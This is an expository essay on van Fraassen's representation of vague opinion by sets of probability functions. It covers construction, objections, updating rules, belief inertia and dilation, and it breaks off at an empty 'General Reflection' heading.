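# Van Fraassen on vague probability: representing opinion by a set of probability functions

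## From a person's judgements to a set of probability functions

Bayesian epistemology describes a person's opinions by degrees of belief, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the rules of probability. The traditional theory gives each person one exact number for every proposition, however little the person has thought about it. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, holds that opinion is seldom so precise. He represents a person's opinion by the set of all probability functions that fit the judgements the person is prepared to make, and he calls this set the person's representor. The proposal belongs to a family of theories known as imprecise probability, which statisticians, economists and engineers also use.

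### Probabilities, and the gaps between judgements

A probability function assigns every proposition a number from 0 to 1. It assigns 1 to any proposition that must be true and 0 to any contradiction. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The conditional probability of X given E, written p(X | E), is p(X and E) divided by p(E), provided p(E) is above zero. The expectation of a quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If a ticket pays $10 when it rains and nothing otherwise, and the probability of rain is 0.3, the ticket has an expectation of $3. Probability is a special case of expectation, because the probability of a proposition is the expectation of a quantity that equals 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false.

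An ordinary person's opinion may not determine an exact probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of whether the Earth's surface will have warmed by more than four degrees on average by 2080. If someone offers 0.75 as their degree of belief, why not 0.75001 or 0.7497? In *Vague Expectation Value Loss* (2006), van Fraassen writes that rain seems likelier to him than no rain, but that whether it seems more than π times as likely "may not be an answerable question". "At least k times as likely as not" means a probability of at least k/(1 + k), so the question is whether the probability of rain is above roughly 0.7585. A person can be confident that it is above 0.5 and have no view about whether it is above 0.7585.

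### Building the representor

Van Fraassen set out the construction in *Belief and the Will* (1984). It starts from a person's epistemic judgements, which are expressed opinions such as "rain seems at least as likely to me as snow". Each judgement is a condition that a probability function either meets or fails. A function p meets the condition about rain and snow when p(rain) is at least as great as p(snow). The person's representor is the set of all probability functions that meet every one of these conditions.

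The representor then determines numerical bounds on the person's probabilities. *Representing Vague Opinion* (McKaughan and Drake 2012) reports the 1984 definition, on which a person's probability for A is at least x and at most y exactly when every member of the representor gives A a value in that range. The lower and upper probabilities of A are the infimum and supremum of the values that members give it. Members need not reach these bounds. If the person judges only that A is more likely than not, the lower probability is 0.5, though every member gives A a value above 0.5. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) gives the example of someone who considers rain at least twice but no more than three times as likely as not, and so has a lower probability of 2/3 for rain and an upper probability of 3/4.

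Entailment between judgements works as it does in logic, with probability functions in place of possible situations. A person's judgements entail a further one when every function that satisfies them all also satisfies it. If no function satisfies them all, the judgements conflict and the person has to give up at least one. If only some of the functions that satisfy them all also satisfy a proposed judgement, the person's opinion leaves that judgement open.

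Van Fraassen was already using the word "representor" in 1984, although philosophers often credit it to his later chapter *Figures in a Probability Landscape* (1990), as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He emphasised judgements even earlier, in *Rational Belief and Probability Kinematics* (1980), which treats the family of epistemic judgements as one of the basic ingredients of any theory of knowledge. The first theory he examined there, however, still took a state of opinion to be a single probability function.

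Van Fraassen names Isaac Levi, Richard Jeffrey and Patrick Suppes as people who had worked out the use of sets before him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Jeffrey argued that real people's preferences are fragmentary and so determine only an infinite set of probability functions. Levi required the set to be convex, meaning that if two functions belong to it, so does every weighted average of them. His reason was that each average is a possible resolution of the conflict between the two. Van Fraassen's method does not require convexity. Judgements like "rain is at least as likely as snow" yield convex sets anyway, since averaging two functions that satisfy the judgement gives a third that satisfies it. But the judgement that two events are independent yields a set that is not convex. Suppose A and B are independent on two functions, with probability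 0.2 each on the first and 0.8 each on the second. The even average of these functions gives A and B probability 0.5 each and gives "both" 0.34, where independence would require 0.25.

### Rain, snow and dry

Suppose tomorrow will be dry, rainy or snowy, with no other outcome and no overlap. A person makes two judgements: dry is as likely as not, and rain is at least as likely as snow. "Dry" then has probability 1/2 in every member, and rain and snow divide the other half between them, with rain taking no less than snow. Writing r for the probability of rain, each member has the form

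rain = r, snow = 1/2 − r, dry = 1/2, where r lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

So the probability of rain, r, ranges from 1/4 to 1/2, and the probability of snow from 0 to 1/4. The two judgements therefore entail that snow is at most a third as likely as no snow, though the person never said so. They also entail that, if it is not dry, rain is at least as likely as not, because the conditional probability of rain is r divided by 1/2, which is at least 1/2. They leave open whether rain is at least twice as likely as snow, because this holds only for the functions in the set with r of at least 1/3.

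Rain-or-snow has probability exactly 1/2 in every member, but the separate intervals for rain and snow don't determine this. Their lower ends add up to 1/4 and their upper ends to 3/4. A function that gives rain 1/2, snow 1/4 and dry 1/4 would fit both intervals but contradict the person's judgement about dry weather. A ticket paying $10 for rain has an expectation between $2.50 and $5, and a ticket paying $10 for snow has an expectation between $0 and $2.50, but the two together have an expectation of exactly $5.

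Rinard (2013) points out in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that intervals can also hide comparisons. Two propositions may have the same interval even though every member of the set gives one of them a higher probability. For a coin of unknown bias, a representor might have one member for each possible chance x of heads strictly between 0 and 1, each treating the tosses as independent. Each member gives "heads on the first toss" probability x and "heads on the first two tosses" probability x squared. Both probabilities range over everything between 0 and 1, but every member gives the first proposition a higher probability than the second. The set therefore represents the person's opinion, and the intervals are a convenient summary of it.

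### What the members have in common

In the 1960s van Fraassen introduced a technique called supervaluation into logic to deal with sentences that are neither true nor false. Others later applied it to vague words. The word "tall", for example, can be made precise in many acceptable ways. On this approach, "Anna is tall" is definitely true if it is true under all of them, and has no definite truth value if it is true under some and false under others.

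Rinard spells out the parallel for opinion and attributes this reading to van Fraassen, among others. Each member of the representor is one way of making the person's opinion precise, and whatever holds in every member is definitely the person's opinion. Her example is the proposition that she will some day find a four-leafed clover. She is more confident of this than that pigs fly, but less confident than that a fair coin will land heads, so both comparisons hold in every member. It is indeterminate whether her confidence is 0.1 or 0.10001, because the members differ on this.

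The whole set represents the person's opinion, and no single function in it is their real opinion. Levi distinguished having an exact degree of belief but being unable to report it, through poor introspection or haste, from having an opinion that itself lacks an exact value. The representor is for opinions of the second kind. In the 1990 chapter, as McKaughan and Drake quote it, van Fraassen treats "my probability is vague, with bounds 0.5 and 1" and "I am ambivalent between the functions in that range" as equivalent, and neither implies an exact probability still to be discovered.

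This fits van Fraassen's view of judgement. In the 1995 paper he distinguishes expressing an attitude from stating that one has it. "Rain seems likely to me", said in the first person about the present, expresses an opinion about the weather. "Tomorrow rain will seem likely to me" states a fact about the speaker, as does someone else's remark about the speaker's beliefs. The difference is easy to miss because the same words in the present tense can either express an attitude or report it. Van Fraassen illustrates it with a marriage proposal. Asked "Will you marry me?", someone replies that she fully intends to, and that statistics show such intentions, when nothing hampers them, are followed by marriage in 78% of cases. Her reply may be entirely true, but she has described her intention as evidence when she was asked to commit herself.

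His other illustration is Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It will rain tomorrow, and I do not believe that it will". The sentence could well be true, but the speaker could not use it to express a coherent state of opinion. Van Fraassen models the coherence of probability judgements on this case, and he later relies on it for much of his defence of General Reflection, the principle that present opinion must lie in the range spanned by the opinions one may later come to have. The members of the representor therefore need not correspond to anything in the person's head. They represent the commitments that follow from the person's judgements so far.

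### Human limits and the demands of evidence

Opinion can be thought vague for two quite different reasons. One is that human beings are finite. Nobody can give every proposition a probability that is exact to indefinitely many decimal places, and a theory of real people should allow for this. If this were the only reason, a precise probability function could still be the ideal that a better reasoner would attain.

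The other, stronger reason is that the evidence may not determine an exact number. *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) describes an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in unknown proportion. Confidence that a ball drawn at random is black should be 0.3. For blue, the evidence only rules out anything above 0.7. Some philosophers allow any exact number from 0 to 0.7. Others hold that a perfect reasoner ought to have the whole range, since choosing 0.35, for example, would go beyond the evidence. Levi thought that refusing to pick a number could come from "a very clear and cool judgement" about the evidence rather than confusion. Mark Kaplan, another defender of sets, went further and called precision the wrong ideal in such cases.

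The principle behind this is that belief should match the character of the evidence. It sounds right, but Lyon assumes it and says he knows of no argument for or against it. Rinard gives examples that count against the cruder versions. A person with no evidence at all should still give probability 1/2 to "if someone tosses a fair coin, it will land heads", so lack of evidence is not sufficient for vagueness. Nor is it necessary, because a large, complicated body of evidence can leave opinion vague where a small one does not.

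Van Fraassen's construction takes a person's judgements as given and defines what they commit that person to. If someone looks at Lyon's urn and judges that the probability of blue is exactly 0.35, then every function in their representor gives blue 0.35, and the construction doesn't rule this out. Anyone who thinks the judgement is an error has to add a rule about which judgements the evidence allows.

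### Equal weights and sharp edges

McKaughan and Drake accept replacing single functions with sets but think that sets still misdescribe most opinions. They imagine an Alaskan fisherman, Pierre, who says it is about three times as likely as not that his boat will catch a king salmon over 80 pounds tomorrow. Exactly three times as likely as not would be a probability of 0.75. Because he said "about", they suggest an interval such as 0.6 to 0.9.

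They complain that the interval treats 0.65 and 0.75 alike, when Pierre surely leans towards 0.75 and grows less comfortable as the number moves away from it. They also complain that the interval includes 0.6 but excludes 0.59, though nothing in Pierre's attitude marks a break there. Sets were introduced because exact numbers are unrealistic, so it is awkward to end up with two exact numbers in place of one.

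The charge of equal weighting is slightly off target, because a representor assigns no weights to its members. If they had equal weights, one could average them into a single precise probability, and the opinion would no longer be vague. McKaughan and Drake have found that the model cannot express how Pierre's opinion clusters. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to describe how people think, which is how they put it. It matters less if the aim is to trace commitments, unless Pierre is willing to voice the leaning as a judgement.

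The complaint about edges is more serious, but it does not apply to every judgement. McKaughan and Drake grant that "more likely than not" has a sharp boundary at 0.5, and in the weather example too the endpoints follow from the judgements. But there is no fact about whether a function that gives the catch a probability of 0.59 satisfies "about three times as likely as not", so no definite set of functions satisfies it. Anyone who sets the lower endpoint at 0.6 is choosing for Pierre. Every function in the set then makes the catch at least one and a half times as likely as not, so in the model that is entailed by what Pierre said.

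Lyon replies that a set of functions is an imperfect model, not meant literally. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Christensen. Lake Champlain has no exact southernmost point, but its extent is much better described by two latitudes than by one in the middle. Lyon agrees that an interval's edges are usually vague, and adds that this is not just a human failing. If the urn contains "about 30" black balls, even a perfect reasoner should have no exact interval for blue. The reply is a reasonable defence of intervals as descriptions, but it is less help with entailment, because a conclusion that depends on an arbitrary edge is itself arbitrary.

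Lyon then offers a richer model, a fuzzy set, in which a function can belong to any degree between 0 and 1 instead of being simply in or out. For his own opinion about rain, he draws a smooth curve over the possible values, a beta distribution with parameters 21 and 6, which peaks at 0.8 and falls away on both sides. The curve rises to about 5, so it needs scaling down to serve as degrees of membership. This model answers both of McKaughan and Drake's complaints, because values near 0.8 count for more and there is no sudden break. Lyon stresses that the degrees are not probabilities that a given function is the right one. If they were, they would again average out to a single number.

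In an experiment, Lyon asked 350 people, recruited online, for a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess on each of 30 questions about future events, then compared ways of pooling the answers. Giving more weight to the best guesses of people with narrower intervals cut the average error by 4.01%, compared with weighting everyone equally. Using the midpoints of the intervals instead of the best guesses, with the same weights, cut the error by only 2.59%. So the best guess contains information that the interval lacks, as McKaughan and Drake would expect of Pierre. The experiment is evidence that opinion has more structure than an interval, but Lyon did not ask anyone for a fuzzy set, so it is not evidence that the structure is a membership curve.

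Rinard doubts that fuzzy sets get rid of the false precision, because one must still say exactly which value is the lowest with any membership at all. Lyon's curve avoids this problem because it covers the whole range from 0 to 1, but its shape is still arbitrary, and he concedes that he cannot tell from his evidence whether a parameter should be 6 or 6.1. Fuzzy sets also create a problem for anyone who wants to keep van Fraassen's notion of entailment. A judgement may hold in all the functions with high membership but fail in a few with low membership, and Lyon gives no rule for deciding whether the person is then committed to it.

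Rinard suggests a more modest reading, on which an interval means only that every number outside it is definitely not the person's degree of belief. This leaves open what is true of the numbers inside. Many intervals are then correct at once, some more informative than others, and no endpoint has to mark a real boundary. But Rinard has to give up the hope of a description that is both fully accurate and as specific as possible.

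### How wide may the set be?

Rinard argues against letting a person's representor include every value from 0 to 1 for a proposition about which the person has no evidence. Several defenders of sets have allowed this. In Rinard's example, Candace is certain that one urn, GREEN, contains only green marbles, but she has no information about the colours in another urn, MYSTERY. Someone is about to draw a marble from each. Candace should definitely have more confidence in getting a green marble from GREEN than in getting one from MYSTERY, so every member of her representor must give the GREEN proposition the higher value. No member can then give the MYSTERY proposition the value 1, so its range cannot be the whole interval from 0 to 1.

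Rinard uses a third urn to argue that dropping only the two endpoints and keeping everything between them is not enough. The urn holds a million marbles, all green but one. Candace should give green from this urn a probability of exactly 0.999999, and she should still be definitely more confident of it than of green from MYSTERY. So every function in her set must give green from MYSTERY a probability below 0.999999, which excludes infinitely many values short of 1.

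Defenders of the full range might say that Candace cannot rule out any proportion of green marbles in MYSTERY, so she should not rule out any of the matching probabilities. Rinard replies that dropping a function from the set is not the same as ruling out a chance. She uses an example from the philosopher James Joyce, who defends wide intervals. A fair coin toss determines whether you draw from an urn of only blue balls or one of only red balls. The chance of drawing blue is then either 1 or 0, and you can rule out neither, but your probability for blue should be exactly 1/2.

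Van Fraassen allows total vagueness. In the 1995 paper he considers what he should think, a year later, about whether he ate a croissant on one particular day. He proposes having a definite opinion about how many he ate per week and a totally vague one about the day itself. The construction permits this because, if he expects three croissant days in a certain week, the probabilities of the seven days must add up to 3, but any single day can still have any value from 0 to 1. Rinard's argument would appeal to a comparison he seems bound to accept, that he is more confident that he ate something that week than that he ate a croissant on the Tuesday. If he makes that judgement, every function giving the Tuesday croissant probability 1 drops out of the set. If he declines to make it, his opinion is still coherent by the construction's standard, even if it looks strange. The argument therefore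 depends on the claim that a reasonable person *ought* to make such comparisons, which needs support from outside the definition of the representor.

Lyon suggests instead that a person with no evidence of any kind should have no degree of belief at all, and that we should expect every model to break down in such cases. That removes the question of which interval to write down, though Lyon uses it mainly against a different objection of Rinard's, that someone who starts from the full range can never learn. His suggestion is hard to reconcile with the urn example. Candace is more confident of drawing green from GREEN than from MYSTERY, which would hardly be possible if she had no attitude to MYSTERY to compare.

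## Updating the whole set on new evidence

When a person with a single probability function p learns that E is true, the standard Bayesian rule replaces each probability p(A) with p(A | E). The usual rule for a representor replaces each member p that gave E a probability above zero with p(· | E), and drops the rest. In *Vague Expectation Value Loss*, van Fraassen calls this a straightforward adaptation of the standard rule but says it brings difficulties.

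In the weather example, each member gave rain a probability r between 1/4 and 1/2, snow 1/2 − r, and dry 1/2. If the person learns that tomorrow will not be dry, each member's probability for rain becomes r divided by 1/2, so rain now ranges from 1/2 to 1, and snow from 0 to 1/2. If they learn instead that it will not snow, each member's probability for rain becomes r/(r + 1/2), which ranges from 1/3 to 1/2.

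The second calculation shows why one has to update each function in the set and not just the intervals. A function that gives rain 1/2, snow 1/4 and dry 1/4 fits the original intervals for rain and snow, and so does one that gives rain 1/4, snow 0 and dry 3/4. Given no snow, the first function puts rain at 2/3 and the second at 1/4. Someone who kept only those two intervals would therefore get a range for rain at least as wide as 1/4 to 2/3, which is at least twice as wide as it should be.

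Members that assigned the evidence probability zero drop out of the set. If the person learns that it will snow, the member with r = 1/2 drops out because it assigned snow probability zero. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* mentions two alternatives. One is to admit only members that assign some probability to everything the person regards as possible. The other is to treat conditional probability as basic, so that p(A | E) may exist even when p(E) is zero. Under all three approaches, a member that assigned the evidence a probability of one in a million stays in the set and counts as much as a member that assigned it 99%, which causes much of the trouble with the rule.

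### Figures

Van Fraassen's 1990 chapter puts each judgement into a standard form, that some quantity g has an expectation of at least 0. Weatherson sets out this form in *On Uncertainty* (1998). For "rain is at least as likely as snow", let g be 1 if it rains, −1 if it snows and 0 if it is dry. The expectation of g is then p(rain) − p(snow), which is at least 0 exactly when the judgement holds. "Dry is as likely as not" takes two judgements, that dry is at least as likely as not and that it is at most as likely as not. Conditional judgements fit the form too. For "if it is not dry, rain is at least twice as likely as snow", let g be 1 for rain, −2 for snow and 0 for dry.

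A figure is a representor fixed by finitely many judgements of this form, and its complexity is the smallest number of judgements needed to fix it. The weather representor is a figure of complexity three. Van Fraassen allows only finitely many judgements because people are finite, so any opinion they can express must be expressible in finitely many judgements. Weatherson doubts that this follows, since one physical brain state might underlie infinitely many dispositions to judge. He grants, however, that actual people have no settled view on most subjects, which is enough to make their opinion vague.

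If there are finitely many possible outcomes, or worlds, each probability function can be pictured as a point in space. A judgement keeps the half-space on one side of a flat boundary, and a figure is the intersection of several half-spaces. Figures are convex because the expectation of g on an average of two functions is the average of its expectations on them. The functions on which A and B are independent form a set that is not convex, so no figure can represent exactly the opinion that A and B are independent. Independence depends on the product of two probabilities, while an expectation is a sum of probabilities with fixed weights. A figure also includes its boundary, so "rain is more likely than not" has to be weakened to "rain is at least as likely as not".

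The loss of independence would not be serious if reasonable opinion had to be convex anyway, as Levi held. But Weatherson points out that Levi's argument concerns a set of just two functions, one giving a proposition 0.4 and the other 0.6. That set may be odd because of the gap between the two values. A set can have no such gaps for any proposition and still not be convex, and Weatherson takes the set of all functions that make A and B independent to be an example. Levi admitted that he had no proof that convexity is required in general.

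### How many judgements an update leaves

In compensation, figures seem easy to update. Weatherson credits van Fraassen with a proof that conditionalizing a figure yields another figure, with a complexity greater by at most two, and outlines the argument. It begins with a single judgement about a quantity g. Any member p that gives both E and not-E some probability is a weighted average of two functions, p given E and p given not-E, so the expectation of g is a weighted average as well. There are then two cases:

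- Some function that is certain of not-E gives g a positive expectation. By mixing in enough of that function, one can bring the overall expectation up to 0 whatever happens on the side of E. Any function that is certain of E could therefore have come from an old member, and the judgement sets no limit on opinion after the update.
- No such function exists. Then nothing on the side of not-E can make up for a negative expectation on the side of E, and the judgement carries over unchanged.

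For a figure with several judgements, the outlined method is to apply this test to each one, collect those that carry over, and add two more to make E certain.

The test is correct for a single judgement, but the step from one judgement to several is mistaken. Weatherson assumes that conditionalizing two sets and then taking their common members gives the same result as conditionalizing their common members. In one counterexample, a person judges that rain is at least as likely as dry weather, and that dry weather is at least as likely as snow, and then learns that it will not be dry. Together the judgements entail that rain is at least as likely as snow, so rain should now have a probability of at least 1/2. Taken separately, neither has any effect, because the first becomes the empty judgement that rain has a probability of at least 0, and the second disappears.

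The problem shows up with the function that makes snow certain. It could have come from a function that meets the first judgement, namely one that already gave snow probability 1 and rain and dry 0, or from one that meets the second, such as a function giving snow and dry 1/2 each. But no function that meets both judgements could have produced it.

Part of the theorem still holds. If there are finitely many worlds, each judgement is a linear inequality in their probabilities, and one can eliminate the worlds outside E one at a time. To eliminate a world, one combines each inequality that sets an upper limit on its probability with each that sets a lower limit. For example, "rain at least as likely as dry" and "dry at least as likely as snow" give "rain at least as likely as snow". The process ends with a finite list of linear inequalities about the worlds inside E, so the result is a figure.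 If infinitely many worlds lie outside E, even three judgements can leave a set with a curved boundary, which no finite list of linear inequalities can describe.

The claim that updating adds at most two judgements fails even in small finite cases. Suppose a person judges that three worlds are each at least as likely as a world n, and that n is at least as likely as each of three others. That makes six judgements. When the person learns that n is not the actual world, each of the first three worlds must still be at least as likely as each of the last three. This takes nine judgements, none of which follows from the rest, and a tenth is needed to make the evidence certain. With k worlds on each side, 2k judgements become k² + 1. Weatherson suggested that easy updating might make up for the inability to express independence, but updating is less easy than he thought. However, a person who wants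 only the new range for one proposition can keep the old judgements and compute the range directly from them.

### Why conditionalize each member?

Most writers on sets of probabilities take the rule for granted. Grove and Halpern (1998), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, asked whether an argument van Fraassen gave for conditionalizing a single function also works for sets. The argument's first premise is that after learning E, a person should give E probability 1. The second is that the level of detail in a description should make no difference. For example, someone who distinguishes only wet from dry days should reach the same probabilities for those as someone who also distinguishes morning rain from afternoon rain, provided both can express the evidence. Van Fraassen proved that conditionalization is the only rule for single functions that meets both conditions.

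To see how the proof works, suppose E divides into five equally likely cases, and A covers two of them. Swapping the labels on the five cases leaves the old function unchanged, so it must leave the new one unchanged too. The new function therefore gives the five cases equal probabilities, and A gets 2/5, which is p(A | E). But if a rule may return a set of functions, swapping labels only has to leave the set as a whole unchanged. The set may contain a function that favours the first case, as long as it also contains functions that favour each of the others to the same extent.

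Grove and Halpern describe six other rules for sets that meet both conditions. One is "constraining", a proposal of Voorbraak's, which treats the evidence as a further condition on the set and keeps only those members that already gave it probability 1. Another is the maximum-likelihood rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied. It conditionalizes only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability and discards the rest. The three rules give quite different results for the original weather representor:

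| Rule | Rain, after "not dry" | Rain, after "not snow" | Snow, after "not rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalizing every member | 1/2 to 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/2 to 1 | exactly 1/2 | exactly 1/3 |
| Constraining | no members left | exactly 1/2 | no members left |

To single out conditionalization, Grove and Halpern add five postulates to van Fraassen's two. First, learning B and then C must have the same result as learning both at once. Second, evidence of which every member was already certain must change nothing. Third, the result for a set must be the union of the results for its members. Fourth, either a single function never turns into more than one, or there is a limit on how many times larger an event's new probability can be than its conditional probability. The postulates up to this point leave only conditionalization and constraining. The fifth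 rules out constraining by requiring at least one case in which some function remains after the update even though no member was certain of the evidence.

The postulate with two versions is meant to exclude a strange rule that satisfies all the earlier postulates. If a function in the set gave the evidence a probability below 1, this rule conditionalizes the function on the evidence combined with each further thing the person might have learned, in turn, and keeps all the results. Any event compatible with the evidence, however improbable, then has probability 1 on some function in the new set. Grove and Halpern concede that the postulate is not "anywhere near as compelling" as van Fraassen's conditions. They suspect that a more natural continuity requirement could replace it, but could not prove this. They also think that other rules, such as maximum likelihood, may suit some circumstances.

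The case for updating each member of the set separately depends on what the members represent. On the supervaluation reading, each member is one way of making the person's opinion precise. It is then natural to update each one separately and to expect a precise function to yield a precise function, so Van Fraassen's original theorem applies to each member. If the set is instead a single, undivided description of the person's uncertainty, those two assumptions need a defence. Maximum likelihood violates the first assumption, because whether a member is kept depends on how well the others predicted the evidence. It also makes the result depend on the order of learning. But it takes into account how well the members predicted the evidence, which conditionalization ignores.

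The best way to update may also depend on the purpose of updating. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, treat updating as a game against a bookie who chooses a function from the set. The person tries to make the worst possible result as good as it can be. In some important special cases the best strategy amounts to conditionalizing, and in others it amounts to ignoring the new information.

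In the 1995 paper, van Fraassen denies that rationality requires a policy of changing one's opinion only by conditionalizing on evidence. As Weatherson describes his position, nobody has to have a complete rule for updating in advance, but any rules a person does have should not conflict with conditionalization.

### Opinions that evidence does not narrow

Conditionalizing every member can leave a person unable to learn from experience, a problem known as belief inertia. Take a series of trials, such as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, each of which is a success or a failure. A common family of probability functions for such cases, the Beta priors, has two settings. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, writes γ for the starting probability of success and λ for the weight of that starting point. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial will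 be a success is

(γλ + s) / (λ + n).

The starting opinion thus counts for as much as λ earlier trials, of which a proportion γ were successes.

Suppose a representor contains every Beta prior, with γ anywhere strictly between 0 and 1 and λ any positive number. The probability of success on the next trial then ranges over everything between 0 and 1, and it still does after 8 successes in 10 trials. The member with γ = 0.093 and λ = 1,000 moves only to 0.1, and some member gives each other value between 0 and 1. If λ is instead 2 in every member, the updated probability is (2γ + 8)/12, so the range shrinks to between 8/12 and 10/12. After 80 successes in 100 trials, it is roughly 0.78 to 0.80.

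Under each Beta prior, the probability of success approaches the true chance as the trials go on. But no number of trials is enough to bring all the priors in the set close to that chance, because some have a λ far larger than the number of trials.

Joyce, who defends wide intervals, accepts this result for the coin. He thinks that someone who knows nothing about the bias also has no settled view about how the tosses should change their opinion. He mentions, without endorsing it, the possible remedy of leaving out members whose starting probability is too close to 0 or 1 and members that rule out some range of biases from the beginning. Vallinder proves that this does not help. Whatever interval the starting probabilities are allowed to fill, and however the trials turn out, every value inside that interval is the final probability of some member.

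Vallinder then suggests a set of Beta priors that he says would permit learning. Each prior has parameters α = γλ and β = (1 − γ)λ, and the ratio of α to β must lie between 1/m and m for some fixed m. This restricts γ but leaves λ free, so it fails for the reason he has just proved. With m = 1.5, γ can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. After 500 successes in 1,000 trials the range is still 0.4 to 0.6, and after 8 successes in 10 it widens to 0.4 to 0.8. An upper limit on λ would solve the problem.

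Vallinder's larger claim is that inertia extends beyond coin examples. He criticizes the view that a representor should contain all and only the functions compatible with the evidence, where compatibility is an objective matter. One plausible constraint for excluding functions before any evidence comes in is that A should have probability x, given that the chance of A is x. But this fixes only conditional probabilities. The probability of A itself is an average over the possible chances, and without evidence nothing fixes the weights in that average. So every proposition that could be either true or false starts with the full range from 0 to 1, and Vallinder argues that a great many keep that range as evidence comes in. He thinks the way out is to let the choice of a starting set be largely subjective. Defenders of sets would then lose much of their advantage over those who choose a single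 function subjectively.

Bradley replies that inertia is sometimes the right result, calling it a feature of the model of complete ignorance rather than a fault. The set of all probability functions includes some that reverse ordinary learning. One of them gives heads probability 1/2 on each of two tosses, but gives "both heads" and "both tails" a tiny probability ε/2 each. After a first head, its probability for a second falls from 1/2 to ε. A person who cannot exclude such functions is in the position of a sceptic about induction and should not expect to learn from the tosses.

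He does not extend this defence to the set of all Beta priors, which contains no such reversals but whose range of probabilities still fails to narrow with evidence. That set expresses some opinion, since every member gives "one head and one tail in the next two tosses" a probability of at most 1/2. Bradley maintains that a large class of other sets escapes the problem. Fixing λ is enough, as the arithmetic above shows, but the choice of λ must then be justified. With λ = 20 in place of 2, the range after 8 successes in 10 is about 0.27 to 0.93. Discussing single functions, Bradley suggests that how quickly one jumps to conclusions is arguably a matter of "epistemic taste".

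Vallinder's argument has less force against van Fraassen, who builds the representor from judgements and does not require it to contain every function the evidence allows. A person might judge that, given 8 successes in 10 trials, another success would be at least twice as likely as not. This judgement has the standard form, and it excludes every function that would give another success a probability below 2/3 after those trials, the same lower limit that λ = 2 produces. The person need not choose a value of λ or have a view about any other run of trials, but they must have made the judgement before the trials or be willing to add it afterwards, because conditionalizing will not supply it.

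## When learning makes opinion vaguer

Conditionalizing every member of the set can make an exact opinion vague, which is worse than leaving a vague opinion as vague as it was. In *Vague Expectation Value Loss*, van Fraassen warns that news with no apparent bearing on a matter can be "destructive of one's explicitly prior expectations". He thought that epistemologists had given the problem too little attention, although it was well known in the technical literature. He concluded that vague opinion seems to need a more complex model if it is to be stable.

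### A fair coin and an unrelated proposition

The standard illustration uses a coin that the person is certain is fair, so that every member gives heads 1/2. Let Q be some unrelated proposition, for example that a certain river is more than 500 kilometres long. The members give Q different probabilities q, from 0.1 to 0.9, and each member makes the coin independent of Q. Each then divides its probability as follows:

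| | Q true | Q false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |
| Tails | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |

Someone tosses the coin, checks whether Q is true, and tells the person whether "heads if and only if Q" is true. If it is, there is a match: either the coin landed heads and Q is true, or it landed tails and Q is false. Every function in the set gives a match probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2. The probability of heads is (q/2)/(1/2) = q given a match, and 1 − q given no match. Since q ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the set, the probability of heads now does too, whichever answer the person hears. A ticket paying $100 for heads had an expectation of exactly $50, and now its expectation ranges from $10 to $90.

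The person also loses the judgement that heads is at least as likely as tails. Before the news, heads and tails had the same probability under every member of the set. After a match, the probability of heads minus that of tails is 2q − 1, which ranges from −0.8 to 0.8, so heads is more likely under some members and tails under others.

Hearing of a match leaves each member's probability for Q unchanged. All the members gave heads a probability of 1/2 beforehand, but only the member with q = 1/2 still does afterwards. The probability of heads rises to 0.8 for a member with q = 0.8 and falls to 0.2 for one with q = 0.2.

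Restricting opinion to figures does not prevent learning from making it vaguer, because the coin representor is a figure. The judgements that define it are that heads and tails are equally likely if Q is true, that they are equally likely if Q is false, and that Q has a probability of at least 0.1 and at most 0.9.

### When dilation occurs

Statisticians call this widening dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) reviews theorems about it and opens with an example of two coin flips. A person gives each flip probability 1/2 of heads but has no opinion about how the flips are connected. Some probability functions in the set therefore make the flips always agree, and others make them always differ. Whichever way the person sees the first flip land, the probability of heads on the second widens from exactly 1/2 to the full range from 0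 to 1.

The theorems turn on dependence. Two propositions A and B are positively dependent on a member p if p(A and B) is greater than p(A) × p(B), so that learning B raises A, and negatively dependent if it is smaller. For a closed, convex set and a yes-or-no question, dilation of A requires at least one member on which A is independent of the answer. Dilation is certain if, for each answer B, two further conditions hold:

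- Some member that gives A its lowest initial probability makes A and B negatively dependent. Learning B then takes that member below the old lower probability.
- Some member that gives A its highest initial probability makes A and B positively dependent. Learning B takes that member above the old upper probability.

In the coin case every member gives heads probability 1/2, so each member's probability for heads is both the lowest and the highest in the set. If there is a match, the members with q = 0.2 and q = 0.8 each meet one of the two conditions, and they swap roles if there is no match.

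If every member of the set makes A independent of every possible answer, learning the answer changes no member's probability for A, so the range stays the same. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, complain that writers on the subject often overlook this. The mistake is easy to make in the coin case, because every member makes heads independent of Q. But the person learns whether the coin matches Q, not whether Q is true, and nearly every member makes heads depend on whether they match.

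Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that a carefully chosen set can avoid dilation within a fixed range of propositions. Among sets of distributions placed symmetrically around the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, the only ones immune to dilation contain every distribution whose highest density is at most k times its lowest, for some k. Immunity here depends on the set's shape, not its size. But the immunity ends once the person also has opinions about independent coins. If any proposition has a vague probability with bounds strictly between 0 and 1, a fair coin and a suitably biased one are enough to produce dilation.

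Suppose Q has a range from 0.6 to 0.9, and a biased coin has probability 2/3 of heads. "Q is true and the biased coin lands heads" then has a range from 0.4 to 0.6. The proposition that a fair coin lands heads if and only if this conjunction is true has probability exactly 1/2. Once the person sees how the fair coin landed, that proposition has a range from 0.4 to 0.6. So anyone who has vague opinions and believes in fair coins is exposed to dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often it affects propositions that people care about.

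### General Reflection

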